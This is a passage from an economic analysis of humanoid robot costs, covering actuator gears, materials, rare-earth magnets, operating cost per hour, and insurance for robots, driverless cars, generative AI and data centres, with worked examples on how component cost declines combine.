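Suppose a motor produces 2 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. A gear ratio of 100 turns this into 200 Nm, minus friction, which is enough for the knee of a full-size humanoid. But it also multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by 10,000, so the gear teeth absorb the shock when the foot hits the ground. A ratio of 9 multiplies the inertia by only 81, so the joint gives way more easily, but it delivers just 18 Nm. Reaching 200 Nm at that ratio would take a motor with eleven times the torque. Because torque per kilogram hardly changes with size, that motor would need roughly eleven times the copper and magnets. Designers can therefore save on precision gears by spending more on materials.

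High gear ratios usually come from a strain-wave gear, also called a harmonic drive. An oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup and pushes the teeth on the outside of the cup into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 100. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but each turn of the plug bends the cup twice, so a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute bends it 360,000 times an hour. A tiny flaw in the steel or an uneven cup wall can then lead to a crack.

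Some joints, such as Optimus's knees, use a planetary roller screw instead, which turns rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between a threaded shaft and nut spread the load over many contact lines. Makers grind the threads in hardened steel to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is slow and requires specialised machines. McKinsey considers roller screws even more prone to shortages than strain-wave gears because so few companies make them.

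#### Where the money goes

The larger of the two actuators in the Berkeley robot avoids precision gears by using 3D-printed plastic ones.

| Part | US price | Chinese price |
|---|---|---|
| Drone motor | $129 | $124 |
| Drive electronics | $19 | $23 |
| Encoder | $3 | $1 |
| Bearings | $23 | $4 |
| Printed gears and housing | $4 | $1 |
| Fasteners, cables and connectors | $10 | $4 |
| Total | $188 | $157 |

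Electronics account for only 12% of the American cost, so even free chips would barely change the price. The printed gears cost a few dollars but are weaker than steel gears and wear faster. Evidence Engineering puts an industrial joint at $500 to $2,000, so the joints for a robot with 20 to 30 of them would cost $10,000 to $60,000.

Most of the difference comes from precision manufacturing and small production runs. The steel in a strain-wave gear costs a few dollars at most. The rest of its price covers cutting, grinding, heat treatment, inspection and rejected parts. According to McKinsey, a supplier also needs dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and long periods of customer testing before it can sell in volume. A $10 million production line that lasts five years adds $200 to the cost of each joint at 10,000 joints a year, and $2 at a million a year.

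One-off machining is an extreme case. Open Source Leg's *Hardware Downloads* page includes a parts list for a research prosthesis with a motorised knee and ankle. The machined parts cost $5,453, the fasteners and bearings $1,127, and the shafts $67. The metal in the machined parts is worth very little compared with their price.

Robot makers can also make more of each part by using fewer designs. Evidence Engineering reports that a patent from the American company Figure AI divides a humanoid's 42 actuators into seven standard sizes. On average, the factory then makes six times as many of each design as it would with 42 different ones, which is about 2.6 extra doublings of production. If each doubling cuts the unit cost by 15%, an actuator would cost about a third less, even if robot sales stayed the same.

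### How fast have machines like these become cheaper?

Industrial robot arms have the longest price record. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that average prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about four-fifths after adjusting for better performance. Those declines, roughly 5% and 10% a year, are far slower than for electronics. US producer prices for electric motors have risen for decades, only slightly more slowly than general inflation. There is no good public price series for precision gears, but Evidence Engineering estimates that Chinese strain-wave gears cost 30% less than imports and are less durable under heavy use.

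Four-legged robots are a more recent test. The largest seller is the Chinese company Unitree. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that its cost per machine fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, or about 19% a year. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* puts sales at 2,403 in 2022 and more than 30,000 over the whole period. If Unitree had sold none before 2022, cumulative output doubled about 3.6 times and the learning rate, the fall in cost with each doubling, was 15%. If it had already sold 3,000, the learning rate was 21%. Both figures are rough because Unitree's mix of models changed, and selling more of a cheaper model lowers the average cost even if no model becomes cheaper to make.

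A learning rate of 15% to 21% is close to that of solar modules, which is encouraging for a product full of motors and gears. Unitree designs and makes its own motors, gears and encoders, so it gains experience at each stage of production and avoids paying suppliers' margins on those parts. Bought-in parts are only 14% to 18% of its costs.

Output growth affects costs as much as the learning rate does. Frost & Sullivan's *Industry Overview*, part of a draft Hong Kong listing document, estimates that the world market for all robot actuators grew 7% a year from 2021 to 2025. Sales of joint modules for humanoids and similar robots in China grew 68% a year. If cumulative output grew at the same rates, a learning rate of 15% would lower costs by about 1.6% a year for ordinary robot actuators and 11% a year for the new joints. The faster rate applies only to what is specific to the new joints,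 such as their gears and assembly. Magnets, copper wire and standard bearings already have huge markets, so robots add little to their cumulative output.

Robot prices do not always fall as fast as the cost of making them. According to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*, Unitree's four-legged robots sold for an average of 27,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, 30% less than in 2022. The cost per robot fell 46%, so the company's gross margin rose. The average price of its humanoids fell 35.7% in a year to 167,600 yuan, about $24,000, but much of that drop came from selling smaller models.

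Competition has since begun to reduce those profits. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) shows Unitree's quarterly gross margin falling from 58.4% to 50.6%. 胡's *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese rival, shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026 and that prices of some models are falling. Robot prices may therefore fall faster than costs for a while.

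### The materials in a 60 kg robot

A full-size industrial humanoid weighs roughly 60 kg. Actuators make up much of that, judging by Arcadian, whose 19 actuators account for 8.6 kg of its 20 kg. The table shows the cost of a plausible mix of materials, using assumed quantities and round prices set on the high side to allow for better grades of metal.

| Material | Weight | Price per kg | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
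| Steel, including magnetic steel for motors | 18 kg | $2 | $36 |
| Aluminium | 22 kg | $3 | $66 |
| Copper | 4 kg | $12 | $48 |
| Neodymium magnets | 3 kg | $100 | $300 |
| Plastics and other materials | 3 kg | $5 | $15 |
| Battery, 2 kWh at the average pack price | 10 kg | $23 | $234 |
| Total | 60 kg | | about $700 |

The total is too high in one respect, because the price of the battery pack includes manufacturing. But it leaves out waste. If machine shops cut away three kilograms of steel and aluminium for every kilogram they kept, and recycled none of it, the total would rise to about $1,000. Some makers use PEEK, a strong, light plastic that costs five to ten times as much as ordinary engineering plastics, according to Roland Berger. Using it for all 3 kg of plastic would add between $60 and $135.

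RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) cites an estimate of about $46,000 for the parts of Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid robot. The raw materials and battery would be 1.5% of that.

| Product | Weight | Price or cost | Per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials in a 60 kg robot | 60 kg | $700 | $12 |
| Typical family car, selling price | 1,500 kg | $30,000 | $20 |
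| Arcadian, parts | 20 kg | $6,800 | $340 |
| Full-size humanoid in 2035, projected selling price | about 70 kg | $25,000 | about $360 |
| Optimus Gen 2, parts | about 60 kg | $46,000 | about $770 |

Cars and robots are better compared by the ratio of price to materials than by price per kilogram, because a car is mostly cheap sheet steel and a robot has a much larger share of magnets and copper. The metal, plastic and glass in a family car cost perhaps $3,000, a tenth of its selling price. At the same ratio, the 60 kg robot would sell for $7,000, compared with $1,200 at a car's price per kilogram. The $7,000 is a rough guide to what the materials would allow, not a forecast, because a humanoid has more precise moving parts per kilogram than a car does.

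Precision manufacturing therefore keeps the cost high today, far above the minimum set by materials. But a company that buys its joints is limited by its suppliers' prices until those suppliers get better at making joints. Roland Berger estimates that critical subsystems such as actuators must become 50% to 90% cheaper for commercial use. Material costs are low enough to allow that, but they are no guide to how long it will take.

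### Magnets and export controls

The motors need magnets of neodymium, iron and boron, usually with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Elon Musk said soon afterwards that the controls were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot. China later suspended some restrictions until 10 November 2026, but robot makers still depend on Chinese magnets.

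If magnets became five times as expensive, the 60 kg robot would cost $1,200 more. That adds under 3% to today's $46,000 parts bill but 11% to the $11,000 bill projected for 2035, so magnet prices matter more as the other parts get cheaper. For now, the greater danger is being unable to buy magnets at all, since a missing $10 magnet can stop work on a robot worth thousands of times as much. Policy creates this shortage, so it can begin or end much faster than a new mine can open.

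Manufacturers can apply dysprosium only along the boundaries between a magnet's crystals, where it is most effective. This cuts the amount needed by 50% to 70%, according to Evidence Engineering. They can also use reluctance motors, which turn by pulling on shaped steel and need no permanent magnets. Appliance makers such as Gree have developed these for air-conditioner compressors, where weight matters little. In a robot, they would need more copper and steel for the same torque, which would make the arm heavier and require a stronger shoulder joint.

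Replacing all Chinese suppliers would cost far more than paying higher prices for magnets. RoboHorizon cites an estimate that switching suppliers would raise the cost of Optimus's parts from $46,000 to $131,000. The $85,000 difference is more than a hundred times the value of the raw materials, so it must come mostly from the price of finished motors, gears, screws and bearings. In the Berkeley parts list, for example, the same bearings cost $23 in the United States and $4 in China. Analysts quoted by Sun in the *South China Morning Post* doubt that Tesla could reach its $20,000 target for Optimus without China's supply chain.

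American buyers may have to pay that higher cost. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026), an opinion article by a founder of the warehouse robotics company Plus One Robotics, mentions a move by the US Federal Communications Commission to ban imports of Chinese humanoids. If the ban took effect, the production experience of Chinese factories would do less to lower robot prices in the United States.

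### From purchase price to cost per hour

A cheap robot that works little or wears out quickly can cost more per hour than an expensive one. Leaving out electricity, which would add less than ten cents an hour,

cost per hour = (price × (capital recovery factor + maintenance rate) + replacement parts) ÷ hours worked + supervision

The capital recovery factor turns the purchase price into equal yearly payments, as in the data centre calculation. With a discount rate of 8% and a life of five years, it is 0.25. The yearly maintenance cost of 10% of the price is an assumption, since no humanoid has a long service record.

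Roland Berger projects an operating cost of about $2 an hour for a robot that sells for $20,000 to $30,000. With these assumptions, a $25,000 robot has to work about 4,400 hours a year, or 12 hours every day, to reach $2 an hour. The table starts from that case and changes one thing at a time, except in the last row.

| Case | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| $25,000 robot, five-year life, 4,400 hours a year | $2.00 |
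| One supervisor at $40 an hour for every 50 robots | $2.80 |
| Two-year life | $3.80 |
| A new $10,000 pair of hands every year | $4.30 |
| One eight-hour shift on weekdays, working 80% of the time | $5.50 |
| One supervisor at $40 an hour for every five robots | $10 |
| $150,000 robot | $12 |
| $150,000 robot, one weekday shift, working 80% of the time | $33 |

The $150,000 price is the low end of the $150,000 to $500,000 range that McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* gives for today's prototypes. The 80% uptime is within the 70% to 85% that Evidence Engineering gives for early deployments. Today's robots could thus cost as much per hour as an American factory worker, even before counting supervision and the work they do more slowly.

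According to McKinsey, most humanoids run only two to four hours on a charge, so working long hours requires swappable batteries or fast charging. The batteries are a minor expense. A robot that works 4,400 hours a year and runs three hours on a charge needs about 1,500 charges, which might wear out one pack a year. A 2 kWh pack at the average price would add five cents an hour, and a pack at ten times that price would add about 50 cents.

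Gears and hands are harder to keep running. Makers of strain-wave gears commonly rate them by the time at which 10% will have failed, often 7,000 to 10,000 hours at the rated load. That is about two years at 4,400 hours a year. If a robot has twelve such gears and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one has failed by then is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

One failed joint can stop the whole machine, so a robot is much less reliable than its parts. Larger gears run at lighter loads last longer but weigh and cost more. McKinsey recommends joints that a technician can swap in minutes. Advanced hands last less than a year in volume applications, according to Roland Berger. Each replacement means paying for precision manufacturing again, so cheaper joints and hands would reduce both the purchase price and the cost of upkeep.

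Few humanoids have worked long enough to test these figures. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots are mainly used in commercial shows and research, and not yet in production work on a large scale. A robot that dances at events for a few hours a week can be worth buying at $16,000, but that doesn't show what a factory robot would cost per hour.

The cost of supervising a robot depends on its software, and could become either negligible or the largest cost. Edwards expects one person to oversee 50 or more robots, stepping in only when something unusual happens. If robots instead needed remote control, each would take nearly all of an operator's attention and cost more per hour than the worker it replaced. Better AI could therefore sharply cut a robot's hourly cost even if its parts got no cheaper.

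The value of an hour of a robot's work depends on how fast the robot is. Edwards puts the best humanoid demonstrations at around 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, and specialised sorting robots at between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. At $12 an hour, the humanoid would cost 1.2 cents a parcel. A machine that sorted 2,500 an hour could cost $30 an hour and match that. A humanoid gains an advantage when it can sort parcels in the morning and load a truck in the afternoon, because it would be working during hours when a specialised machine would be idle.

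## Does insurance for AI and robots get cheaper with scale?

A cost of about $2 an hour for a humanoid robot does not include insurance, which pays when a machine injures someone or damages property. Insurance could get cheaper as robots and AI systems spread, because insurers learn from each year of claims, but that depends on which part of the premium is largest.

### What goes into a premium

A premium, the yearly price of a policy, has to cover expected claims and the cost of selling policies and handling claims. It also includes a charge for uncertainty, because the insurer may have misjudged the risk, and a charge for losses that strike many customers at once. The insurer has to hold capital to pay for those losses, and the investors who provide it want a return even in years when nothing goes wrong. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that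 it is expected only once in 200 years.

Suppose each robot of one model has a 1% chance per year of causing an accident that costs $50,000. The expected cost is $500 per robot, but the insurer has to estimate it from past accidents. The standard error of that estimate is

standard error = $50,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ N) ≈ $5,000 ÷ √N

where N is the number of robot-years on record. With 100 robot-years the error is about $500, as large as the expected cost itself. With a million it is $5.

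If there is also a 1-in-100 chance each year that a bad software update makes a tenth of all the robots cause such an accident, the expected yearly cost rises by only $50 per robot. But in the bad year the insurer pays an average of $5,000 per robot, and it needs capital to cover that. If investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, the charge is $400 per robot each year. Insuring ten times as many robots takes ten times the capital, so the charge per robot stays the same.

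The table assumes that the insurer adds one standard error to its price and spends $150 per robot on administration.

| Robot-years on record | Expected claims | Administration | Uncertainty | Shared fault | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $550 | $150 | $500 | $400 | $1,600 |
| 10,000 | $550 | $150 | $50 | $400 | $1,150 |
| 1,000,000 | $550 | $150 | $5 | $400 | $1,105 |

Ten thousand times as much data cuts the premium by 31%, and nearly all of that saving comes from the first hundredfold increase. After that, the shared fault accounts for more than a third of the premium. An insurer with many unrelated customers can charge less for the risk of a shared fault, because the same capital also backs policies on houses and ships. The robot maker can also lower the charge by sending each update to a tenth of the robots first. If the fault shows up there, the bad year costs $500 per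 robot instead of $5,000, and the charge falls to $40.

Shared faults are common in software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Driverless cars have had them too. After a car run by the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

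#### How long old data stays useful

Actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, use a standard formula to decide how far to trust a customer's own record:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average, with Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the customer's own experience, and K is the amount of experience at which the customer's record and the group average count equally. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this formula to 648 crashes reported by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, over about 116 million miles of driving in four American cities.

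Jang's results imply a K of about 56 million miles. Phoenix had 47 million miles, so its own record got a weight of 0.46. Blending Phoenix's rate of 2.9 crashes per million miles with the average of 5.6 gave an estimate of 4.4. Phoenix would need about 500 million miles for its own record to get 90% of the weight, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then. Human drivers change slowly as a group, but Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk, so some of the old data loses value each time the product improves.

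Expanding to a new place also brings back uncertainty. For a hypothetical launch in Boston, Jang's model gives a range of 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That is lower than the actual rate in any of the four cities, so the wide range is more believable than the middle estimate.

### Claims against driverless cars

The best evidence that automation can reduce claims comes from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. It worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make for compensation when a car harms them or damages their property. These claims roughly measure the crashes a driver was responsible for.

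The first study covered 3.8 million miles without a human driver. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo had no injury claims. It had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers in the same areas. The second study, which Waymo (2024) summarised, covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The table uses the published reductions to estimate how many claims to expect from human drivers, and its last column shows how far chance could move the result with so few Waymo claims.

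| Type of claim | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 77–95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 71–99% |

Even the low ends of these ranges are large improvements. Waymo also beat the newest human-driven cars, which have driver-assistance systems such as automatic braking, by 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

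The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo helped produce it, and the human claim rates depend on estimates of how far insured drivers travel, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* warns may be inaccurate. Injury claims can take years to arrive and settle. The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven, so 25 million miles are too few to measure how often fatal accidents happen, and these lead to some of the largest awards.

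Waymo has driven much further since then, passing 200 million miles in February 2026. The newer public data count crashes instead of claims. Jang's data contain 5.6 crashes per million miles, while the Swiss Re study found 0.43 claims. Operators have to report many crashes regardless of who caused them, and Waymo said its car was stationary in 55% of its crashes in an earlier period. Crash rates also varied by city, and the rate in Austin was three and a half times the rate in Phoenix.

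Waymo does not publish what it pays for insurance, so outsiders cannot check whether its premiums have fallen with its claims. The worked example suggests that premiums would fall by less than claims. If ordinary accidents became 90% rarer, the premium in the bottom row would drop from $1,105 to about $655, or 41%, because administration and the charge for a shared fault would remain. The cost of each claim could also rise, since juries may award more against a large technology company than against an ordinary driver.

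### What happened in aviation, motor and cyber insurance

Airline insurance is the most encouraging precedent. The United States had about 40 fatal accidents per million airline departures in 1959 and fewer than two a decade later. Insurance became cheap along with flying. S&P Global Ratings estimates aviation premiums worldwide at around $5 billion a year, and airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so insurance costs roughly a dollar per passenger.

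Despite that long decline, airlines were exposed to losses that hit many of them at once. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers cancelled much of the airlines' war and terrorism cover at a week's notice, and governments had to replace it. In 2019, regulators grounded nearly 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft after the same flight-control software contributed to two crashes. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, of which its insurers paid about $500 million.

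Car insurance in the United States has become more expensive even as crashes have become less deadly. Deaths per mile on American roads have fallen by more than half since the early 1980s, yet by 2024 the consumer price index for motor insurance had risen about eightfold, while prices in general had tripled. Each claim became more expensive because medical care and repair labour cost more, and because American juries now make awards above $10 million more often, particularly against companies with truck fleets.

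Better electronics seem to reduce insurance claims, but they can make each repair more expensive. Comparing Waymo's two sets of percentages suggests that the newest human-driven cars have roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car. But a bumper that once needed only paint may now contain radar and parking sensors, and a new windscreen may mean recalibrating a camera. The sensors get cheaper, but the technician's time does not. Robots will probably have the same problem, since a cheap camera inside a precision hand still takes an hour of skilled work to replace.

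Cyber insurance shows how quickly a price can change when losses are correlated. Criminals learned to attack many companies with the same ransomware, and American cyber insurance rates more than doubled during 2021. Insurers then demanded better security from customers and stopped covering some attacks by governments. Rates have fallen since 2023, partly because of competition and fewer losses per customer.

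Some risks never became cheap enough for private insurers to carry alone. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) lists nuclear power and terrorism among the problems that governments helped to solve, through laws such as the US Price-Anderson Act and schemes such as Britain's Pool Re. In both cases, the obstacle was the size of the worst possible loss, which years of safe operation do not reduce.

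### Insurers exclude generative AI

Insurers can also respond to an uncertain risk by refusing to cover it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the American company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which most businesses buy to cover harm to other people. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk designed them to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure".

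The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, and a warehouse robot that turns spoken instructions into movements might too, because its movements could count as responses. Courts have not yet settled whether it does.

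Insurers adopted the forms quickly. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co argues in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the forms help insurers define and price the risk. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which could leave customers disputing claims.

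Premiums are a misleading measure of cost when insurers add exclusions. If a company renews its policy at the same price but with generative AI excluded, its expected costs go up because it now has to pay for any AI accident itself.

Specialist AI policies exist, but Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought one. Her company, DLTASKOP, sells data to insurers and so benefits from concern about this gap in cover. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models, paying out if a model makes more errors than an agreed limit. For this kind of policy, the insurer can run a model on thousands of test cases before setting a price, which shrinks the uncertainty charge much faster than waiting for accidents. The tests only help if they resemble real use, and customers who run the same model still share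 its faults.

The law can require insurance. In 2018 it was still unclear who would pay for a driverless car's accidents, and Britain was the only country that had begun changing its rules, according to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018). The British approach covers these accidents under ordinary motor insurance, so victims are paid quickly and the insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. A rule like this puts a price on the risk but does not make the accidents cheaper.

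### Data centres too large to insure

Large data centres pose a different problem because they concentrate so much value in one place. Construction can cost more than $20 billion, and installing processors and other technology can double that, according to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026). Suppose ten $2 billion sites in different regions each have an independent 1-in-500 chance per year of total destruction. The expected loss is $40 million a year, the same as for one $20 billion campus with the same chance of destruction. But two or more of the ten sites would be destroyed in the same year only about once in 5,600 years, so their insurer can plan for a $2 billion loss, while the campus's insurer has to be able to pay $20 billion.

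The table compares the values with what insurers offer. The figures come from Snape (2026), in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, and from Swiss Re and Aon (2026). Aon and Willis are brokers that combine money from many insurers.

| Value or cover for one site | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cover needed for a traditional data centre | about $2 billion |
| Construction of a very large campus | $20 billion |
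| The same campus with its technology installed | about $40 billion |
| Munich Re, one construction project | about $0.25 billion |
| Willis, combined cover | about $3 billion |
| Aon, combined cover, April 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| Aon, combined cover, July 2026 | $5 billion |

Insurance cover for data centers is growing fast. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* reports that some large insurers now offer a few billion dollars for a single site. But S&P analyst Patricia Kwan told the construction magazine ENR that the insured share of a campus is "only a third, maybe at best half". Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, puts the uninsured share lower, at up to half of the value.

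Part of the gap comes from how much cover lenders require. Insurers prefer to cover the largest plausible loss, because a fire or tornado would rarely destroy a whole campus, but lenders want the full construction cost covered. A site can therefore have less cover than its lenders ask for but more than it is ever likely to use. This is how the broker Willis can argue that some data centres have too much insurance (Rosanes, 2026, *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*).

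The largest limits are for physical damage. In April, Aon's programme offered $3.5 billion for construction, damage and the resulting lost business, but only $400 million for cyber attacks and technology errors and $200 million for liability, according to Insurance Business' *Aon raises data center insurance program to $3.5 billion*. Outages without physical damage rarely trigger a damage-based policy, according to Wood (2026), *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*. Power supply problems cause 45% of data centre outages, and many of these outages involve no physical damage.

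#### What the premium adds to the cost

S&P Global Ratings estimates that data centres could bring in $10 billion of premiums in 2026 and that the world's data centres have an insurable value of over $2 trillion. Premiums would therefore be roughly 0.5% of value a year. At that rate, insuring a 1-gigawatt site that cost $44 billion would cost $220 million a year, less than 3% of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost. The 0.5% rate is a crude estimate because it mixes policies for construction and finished sites and doesn't account for what owners leave uninsured.

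The uninsured part could also make borrowing more expensive. Kwan told Snape that it goes back to the developer and affects the credit rating of the data centre's debt. If lenders charged one percentage point more on $22 billion of debt, the extra interest would start at $220 million a year, as much as the whole premium. Wells (2026) reports that S&P has also warned that the gap could limit how much lenders will provide. Technology companies with plenty of cash can avoid this by carrying the risk themselves, often through insurance companies they own.

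Forecasts do not show insurance getting cheaper as the industry grows. Swiss Re cites an estimate that yearly data centre premiums will rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030, while the sector expands by 14% a year. Depending on the starting year, premiums per unit of capacity would rise by about 20% to 35%. More expensive equipment per megawatt could account for the whole increase, so insurers are not necessarily raising their rates.

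Experience with older buildings helps only a little in setting those rates. In a 15-year study by the insurer FM, fires caused only 10.9% of data centre losses but 42.3% of their cost. AI servers now often have lithium batteries inside the racks, which add a new way for fires to start, and liquid cooling brings more water close to the electronics. Few of the new sites have been running long enough to have a useful loss record. Hail and tornadoes are a growing concern because developers are building in places with cheap land and power, such as Texas.

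### Why insurance needs its own category

The price of insurance falls like that of electronics only at first, when each new year of data removes much of the uncertainty. Later, the premium depends on how often accidents happen, how much each one costs in court awards and repairs, and how many customers a single fault or storm can affect. Repair and medical costs depend heavily on wages, so they behave like the cost of site labour in construction. Accident rates can fall quickly if the software improves, but doubling output doesn't guarantee that they will.

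Growth can even make the last part worse. If a few companies' models controlled most robots, one bad update could cause accidents in factories, hospitals and homes on the same day, and insurers would have fewer unrelated robots to spread the loss over. Swiss Re Institute lists an outage at an AI provider among the events that could cause losses for many customers worldwide. Robots with different software, updated in stages, would be cheaper to insure than the same number of identical ones.

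The $1,105 premium in the example adds about 25 cents an hour for one robot working 4,400 hours. That is modest beside an operating cost of $2 an hour, but cheaper motors and gears alone would not reduce it. The injury a robot can cause depends on its strength, its speed and who is nearby, so a $10,000 robot can hurt someone as badly as a $100,000 one.

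## What happens to the total when its parts get cheaper at different speeds?

A robot's owner pays for chips, gears, power and insurance together, and these get cheaper at different speeds or not at all. To forecast the whole bill, let each part follow its own rate and add up the results:

total cost after t years = c₁e^(μ₁t) + c₂e^(μ₂t) + …

Here c is a part's cost today and μ its yearly rate of change. In a short time each part's cost changes in proportion to μ times its current size. Adding up those changes and dividing by the total gives the rate for the whole product:

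μ_total = s₁μ₁ + s₂μ₂ + …

where s is each part's share of the total cost at that moment. The total's rate is the average of the parts' rates, weighted by cost share.

The shares do not stay put. A part that gets cheaper quickly shrinks out of the total, so its rate counts for less each year, and the total's decline slows towards the rate of the slowest part. Each year the decline slows by about

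s₁(μ₁ − μ_total)² + s₂(μ₂ − μ_total)² + …

If each part's cost keeps changing at its own constant rate, the total's decline can slow or continue at the same rate, but never speed up.

### A robot over ten years

A hypothetical $100 robot has $20 of electronics, whose cost falls at a log rate of 0.30 a year (26%), and $80 of mechanical parts, whose cost falls at 0.05 (5%). These figures are plausible, though not a forecast, because sensors and computing make up 20% to 35% of the parts cost of a commercial humanoid, and the prices of industrial robot arms fell roughly 5% a year. The robot's total cost initially falls at a log rate of 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 a year.

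| Year | Electronics | Mechanical parts | Total | Yearly decline in the total | Total if the starting rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $80.00 | $100.00 | 9.5% | $100.00 |
| 5 | $4.50 | $62.30 | $66.80 | 6.5% | $60.70 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $48.50 | $49.50 | 5.4% | $36.80 |
| 20 | $0.05 | $29.40 | $29.50 | 4.9% | $13.50 |

After ten years the robot costs 49.5% of its starting price, whereas extending the initial rate of decline gives 37%. After twenty years the extrapolated price is less than half of what the robot costs.

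In the example, doubling the mechanical rate lowers the robot's cost more over ten years than doubling the electronics rate. After ten years, the robot costs $30.40 if the mechanical rate is doubled to 0.10 and $48.60 if the electronics rate is doubled to 0.60. Doubling the electronics rate gives the lower cost for about the first year, since it raises the combined starting rate to 0.16, compared with 0.14 for doubling the mechanical rate.

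*A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* warns against applying the rate at which solar modules get cheaper to a whole solar installation. Modules make up only about 15% of a solar farm's cost, so if their price fell 10% a year for another decade and nothing else changed, the farm would get about 10% cheaper. Applying the module's rate to the whole farm would predict a 65% fall.

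#### Why past data can hide the slowdown

Ferioli, Schoots and van der Zwaan (2009), in *Use and limitations of learning curves for energy technology policy*, fitted two experience curves to old price data for gas turbines, covering roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative output. A single curve with a learning rate of 13% fitted well. A two-part curve, in which 80% of the cost had a learning rate of 24% and the other 20% never fell, fitted slightly better.

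Both curves start at the same cost and put the price at 25% of its original level after a thousandfold increase in output. After a millionfold increase, the single curve gives 6% and the two-part curve 20%. The past data fit both curves almost equally well. Ferioli and colleagues chose the 20% because it fitted best, without checking it against a turbine maker's actual costs, so the exercise shows only that the data are compatible with a part whose cost falls slowly.

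Forecasting each part separately is the better way to predict a product's total cost. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) argues for this approach for water electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen, because their components may get cheaper through different mechanisms. But the errors in the separate forecasts may not cancel. If two equal halves of a cost are each uncertain by 20%, the total is uncertain by 14% when the errors are independent and by 20% when they move together. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) reports that learning rates are often correlated.

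### Amdahl's law and the cost disease

Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, after an argument about computers with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967). If only part of a program can run faster, the rest limits the gain. For example, a program that spends 75% of its time on work that becomes instantaneous runs only four times as fast. Similarly, free electronics would cut the robot's price by only 20%.

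Amdahl's law holds the slow part fixed, but the cost of that part may rise through Baumol's cost disease, in which jobs that take as many hours as before become more expensive because their wages rise with productivity in other industries. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* compares watchmaking with violin playing. Over three hundred years, the number of watches one worker could make in a year rose more than a hundredfold, while a violinist's productivity probably did not double, so concerts became far more expensive relative to watches.

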